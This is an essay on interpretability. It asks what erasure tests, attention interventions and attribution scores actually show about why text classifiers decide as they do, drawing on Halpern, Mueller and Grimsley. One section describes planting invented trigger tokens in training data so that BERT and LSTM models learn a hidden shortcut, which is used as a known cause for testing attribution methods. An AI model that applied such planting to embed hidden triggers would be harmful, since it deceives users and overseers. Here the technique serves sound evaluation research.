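A flip shows that the decision depended on the removed word, given the other words and the replacement. It doesn't show that the word was the only cause, because that would require that removing any other word leaves the decision unchanged. This condition fails whenever the decision depends on a combination of words. In "not bad", for example, removing either word flips the decision, so each seems to be the only cause when tested alone.

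Halpern's formal definition also requires only that *some* alternative value prevent the outcome, which is very permissive for words. Replacing "Friday" with "dreadful" may well flip the decision on a mildly positive review, and that would make "Friday" a but-for cause. A replacement rule narrows the claim by fixing the alternative. The review is negative because it contains "waste" *rather than a mask token*, and the claim is incomplete unless it mentions the mask token. *Causes and Explanations* makes a similar point about fires, noting that something may cause a fire in June as opposed to a fire in May.

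Which item's erasure flips the decision can depend on the order of erasure, so the last item erased before a flip is not necessarily more important than the others. In the "or" case, erasing $x_1$ and then $x_2$ flips the decision at $x_2$, while the opposite order flips it at $x_1$. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in methods that search a network one connection at a time. These methods often keep only one member of an "or", and the order of the search determines which one.

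A flip in one review is also evidence only about that review. Halpern distinguishes claims about particular events, such as "this man's smoking caused his cancer", from general claims, such as "smoking causes cancer". To show that a classifier generally treats "waste" as negative, an experimenter needs to test many texts that contain the word.

If replacing a smaller set of tokens also flips the decision, then the ranking didn't find the smallest set. This is the only inference that needs no further premise about causation. It requires only that the comparison use the same classifier, text and replacement rule.

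The conclusion is narrow, however, because even the smallest set of words that flips the output can leave out words that mattered. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest set whose *removal* destroys an output contains every member of each "or" but only one member of each "and". The reverse holds for the smallest set that *preserves* the output. This difference also explains why the AOPC limits that Edin and colleagues calculated for their toy models differ. For "not bad", the smallest flipping set is one word, which is a misleading explanation of why the review is positive.

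### From an attended item to a word

Mueller shows that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain, so a decision may not depend on a word even when the word affects the vector at its position and the decision depends on that vector. For example, suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but doesn't survive because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

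The same can happen in a classifier. Suppose the decision on "a terrible, awful film" depends on the vector at "terrible". When the experimenter masks that word, a recurrent encoder computes a different vector at that position, but the new vector may hold evidence from "awful" and support the same class. In that case, the vector depends on the word and the decision depends on the vector, but masking the word does not change the decision.

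Mueller gives two conditions that together guarantee the conclusion. The first event must be able to produce every value of the intermediate event, and the intermediate event must lie on every path to the outcome. A classifier without an encoder meets both conditions because each word affects the output only through its own item. A recurrent encoder violates the second because it spreads each word's influence over many positions. Inferring that a word matters because the attended item matters therefore requires assuming that the word acts only through that item. Concluding that the word explains all of the item's effect also requires assuming that the item contains nothing from other words.

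### Can anyone change attention and nothing else?

Grimsley and colleagues argue that no one can intervene surgically on attention weights. They rely on James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must let us work out what would have happened if its factors had been different. In their simplest example, A affects C both directly and through B, so isolating the direct link between A and C requires holding B fixed.

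Their argument confuses setting a value in a computation with changing how the model produces that value. In Halpern's formal system, setting $X$ to $x$ creates a new model that is identical to the old one except that $X = x$ replaces the equation for $X$. In a classifier with one attention layer, setting the weights replaces only the step that computes them. The resulting changes in the weighted sum and the output are the effect that the experimenter wants to measure. Few sciences allow such clean control. Mueller and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) both treat a network's computation as its complete causal graph, in which researchers can inspect every connection.

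Changing how the model produces the weights is a much larger intervention, because it means changing the parameters of the attention layer or the encoder, which would alter the weights on every text. Testing whether this output depended on these weights doesn't require that change.

Grimsley and colleagues also say that a variable resists surgical intervention if it affects the outcome only through other variables, because holding those others fixed would block the effect. But an experimenter testing whether a variable makes any difference at all should let those other variables respond, because they carry its effect. The complaint that outputs don't change smoothly as the weights change applies only to the class label, which jumps from one class to another. The probabilities used to choose the label are a smooth function of the weights.

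Several parts of the objection still hold. Because the weights sum to 1, changing one means changing at least one other. An erasure test changes the whole set of weights, and sharing out the erased weight differently, such as by giving it all to the next item, could change the result. The objection is also right about words, since no experiment on the weights alone can undo the encoder's mixing of information across words. In a transformer, changing the weights in one layer alters the vectors and weights in later layers, so the experimenter measures the total effect. To isolate the direct effect, the experimenter has to hold the later values fixed.

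Grimsley and colleagues add that people can follow only so many causal relations at once, so a long list of true statements about single weights may explain nothing. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones. Their doubt about how much people can understand is reasonable, but it doesn't make the individual causal statements false.

### Classifiers with a planted cause

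Another way to judge an importance ranking is to build a classifier whose reason for its output is already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* with film-review sentences from SST-2, full IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They inserted invented tokens at random positions in copies of these texts and labeled each copy by its token alone, with one token for class 0 and another for class 1. They added the copies to the original training data, enlarging it by 20 percent, and trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM.

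They then checked that the models used the tokens. On new texts with planted tokens, the models were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Models trained only on the original data scored 50 percent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

Planting a token is close to a randomized experiment, because the token is unrelated to the rest of the text. It shows that the class depends on which token is present, without damaging any input.

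In a harder version, a token set the label only if a particular second token was also present, which is an "and". The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method placed at the top of its ranking on IMDB. (LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each review, and integrated gradients used a mask or "unknown word" baseline.)

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, pair | BERT, one token | BERT, pair |
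|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

On the LSTM, every method finds a single decisive token but does poorly on pairs. A method that always found one token of a pair and missed the other would score 0.50. The best method depends on the model. Gradient length is excellent on BERT, but on the LSTM for toxic comments it found the single token only 37 percent of the time.

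Bastings and colleagues did not test attention weights, though the same procedure would work for them. Each result comes from a single training run. An invented token that fully determines the label is also far easier to find than evidence spread over a whole review. A method that fails this test is therefore a poor choice for finding such shortcuts, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method would work on ordinary text.

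Their design also implies that removal would sometimes miss a known cause, though this is not one of their findings. In the balanced review datasets, about half of the texts already agree with the label that the planted token sets. If an experimenter deletes the token from one of those texts, the model can still reach the same decision from the review's own words. An erasure test would then find no flip, even though the model is known to use the token. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the planted token always contradicts the original label, and the methods did about equally well.

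### Known edits to sentiment

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ by a known edit. Some edits delete the only sentiment word from a sentence, and others add a sentiment clause to a neutral one. The study examines features inside GPT-2 Small, obtained with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal vector into thousands of parts, few of which are active at once. A good importance score should rank the features that changed above those that did not.

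In a first check of whether GPT-2 responded to the edits, its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of the deletions and 70 percent of the insertions. The cause is therefore less certain than in the planted-token experiments, where the models responded almost every time.

Shapley-based scores ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 percent of the time for insertions and 52 percent of the time, about chance, for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. They warn that when ablating a feature has no effect, one shouldn't conclude that no feature carries the effect.

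The warning is sound, since it follows from the "or" case alone. But adding a clause is a bigger edit than deleting a word, so the size of the edit could explain some of the gap between insertions and deletions.

They also found that three scoring methods agreed with one another far more than with the results of interventions. With a nonlinear probe, a small classifier that predicts sentiment from the features, the methods' scores had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. This supports the earlier doubt about treating agreement between gradients and leave-one-out as independent confirmation. But the scores explained the probe's output, while the interventions measured GPT-2's output. A score could describe the probe perfectly and still predict GPT-2's behavior badly, so the low correlations don't show that the scores were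 unfaithful to the probe.
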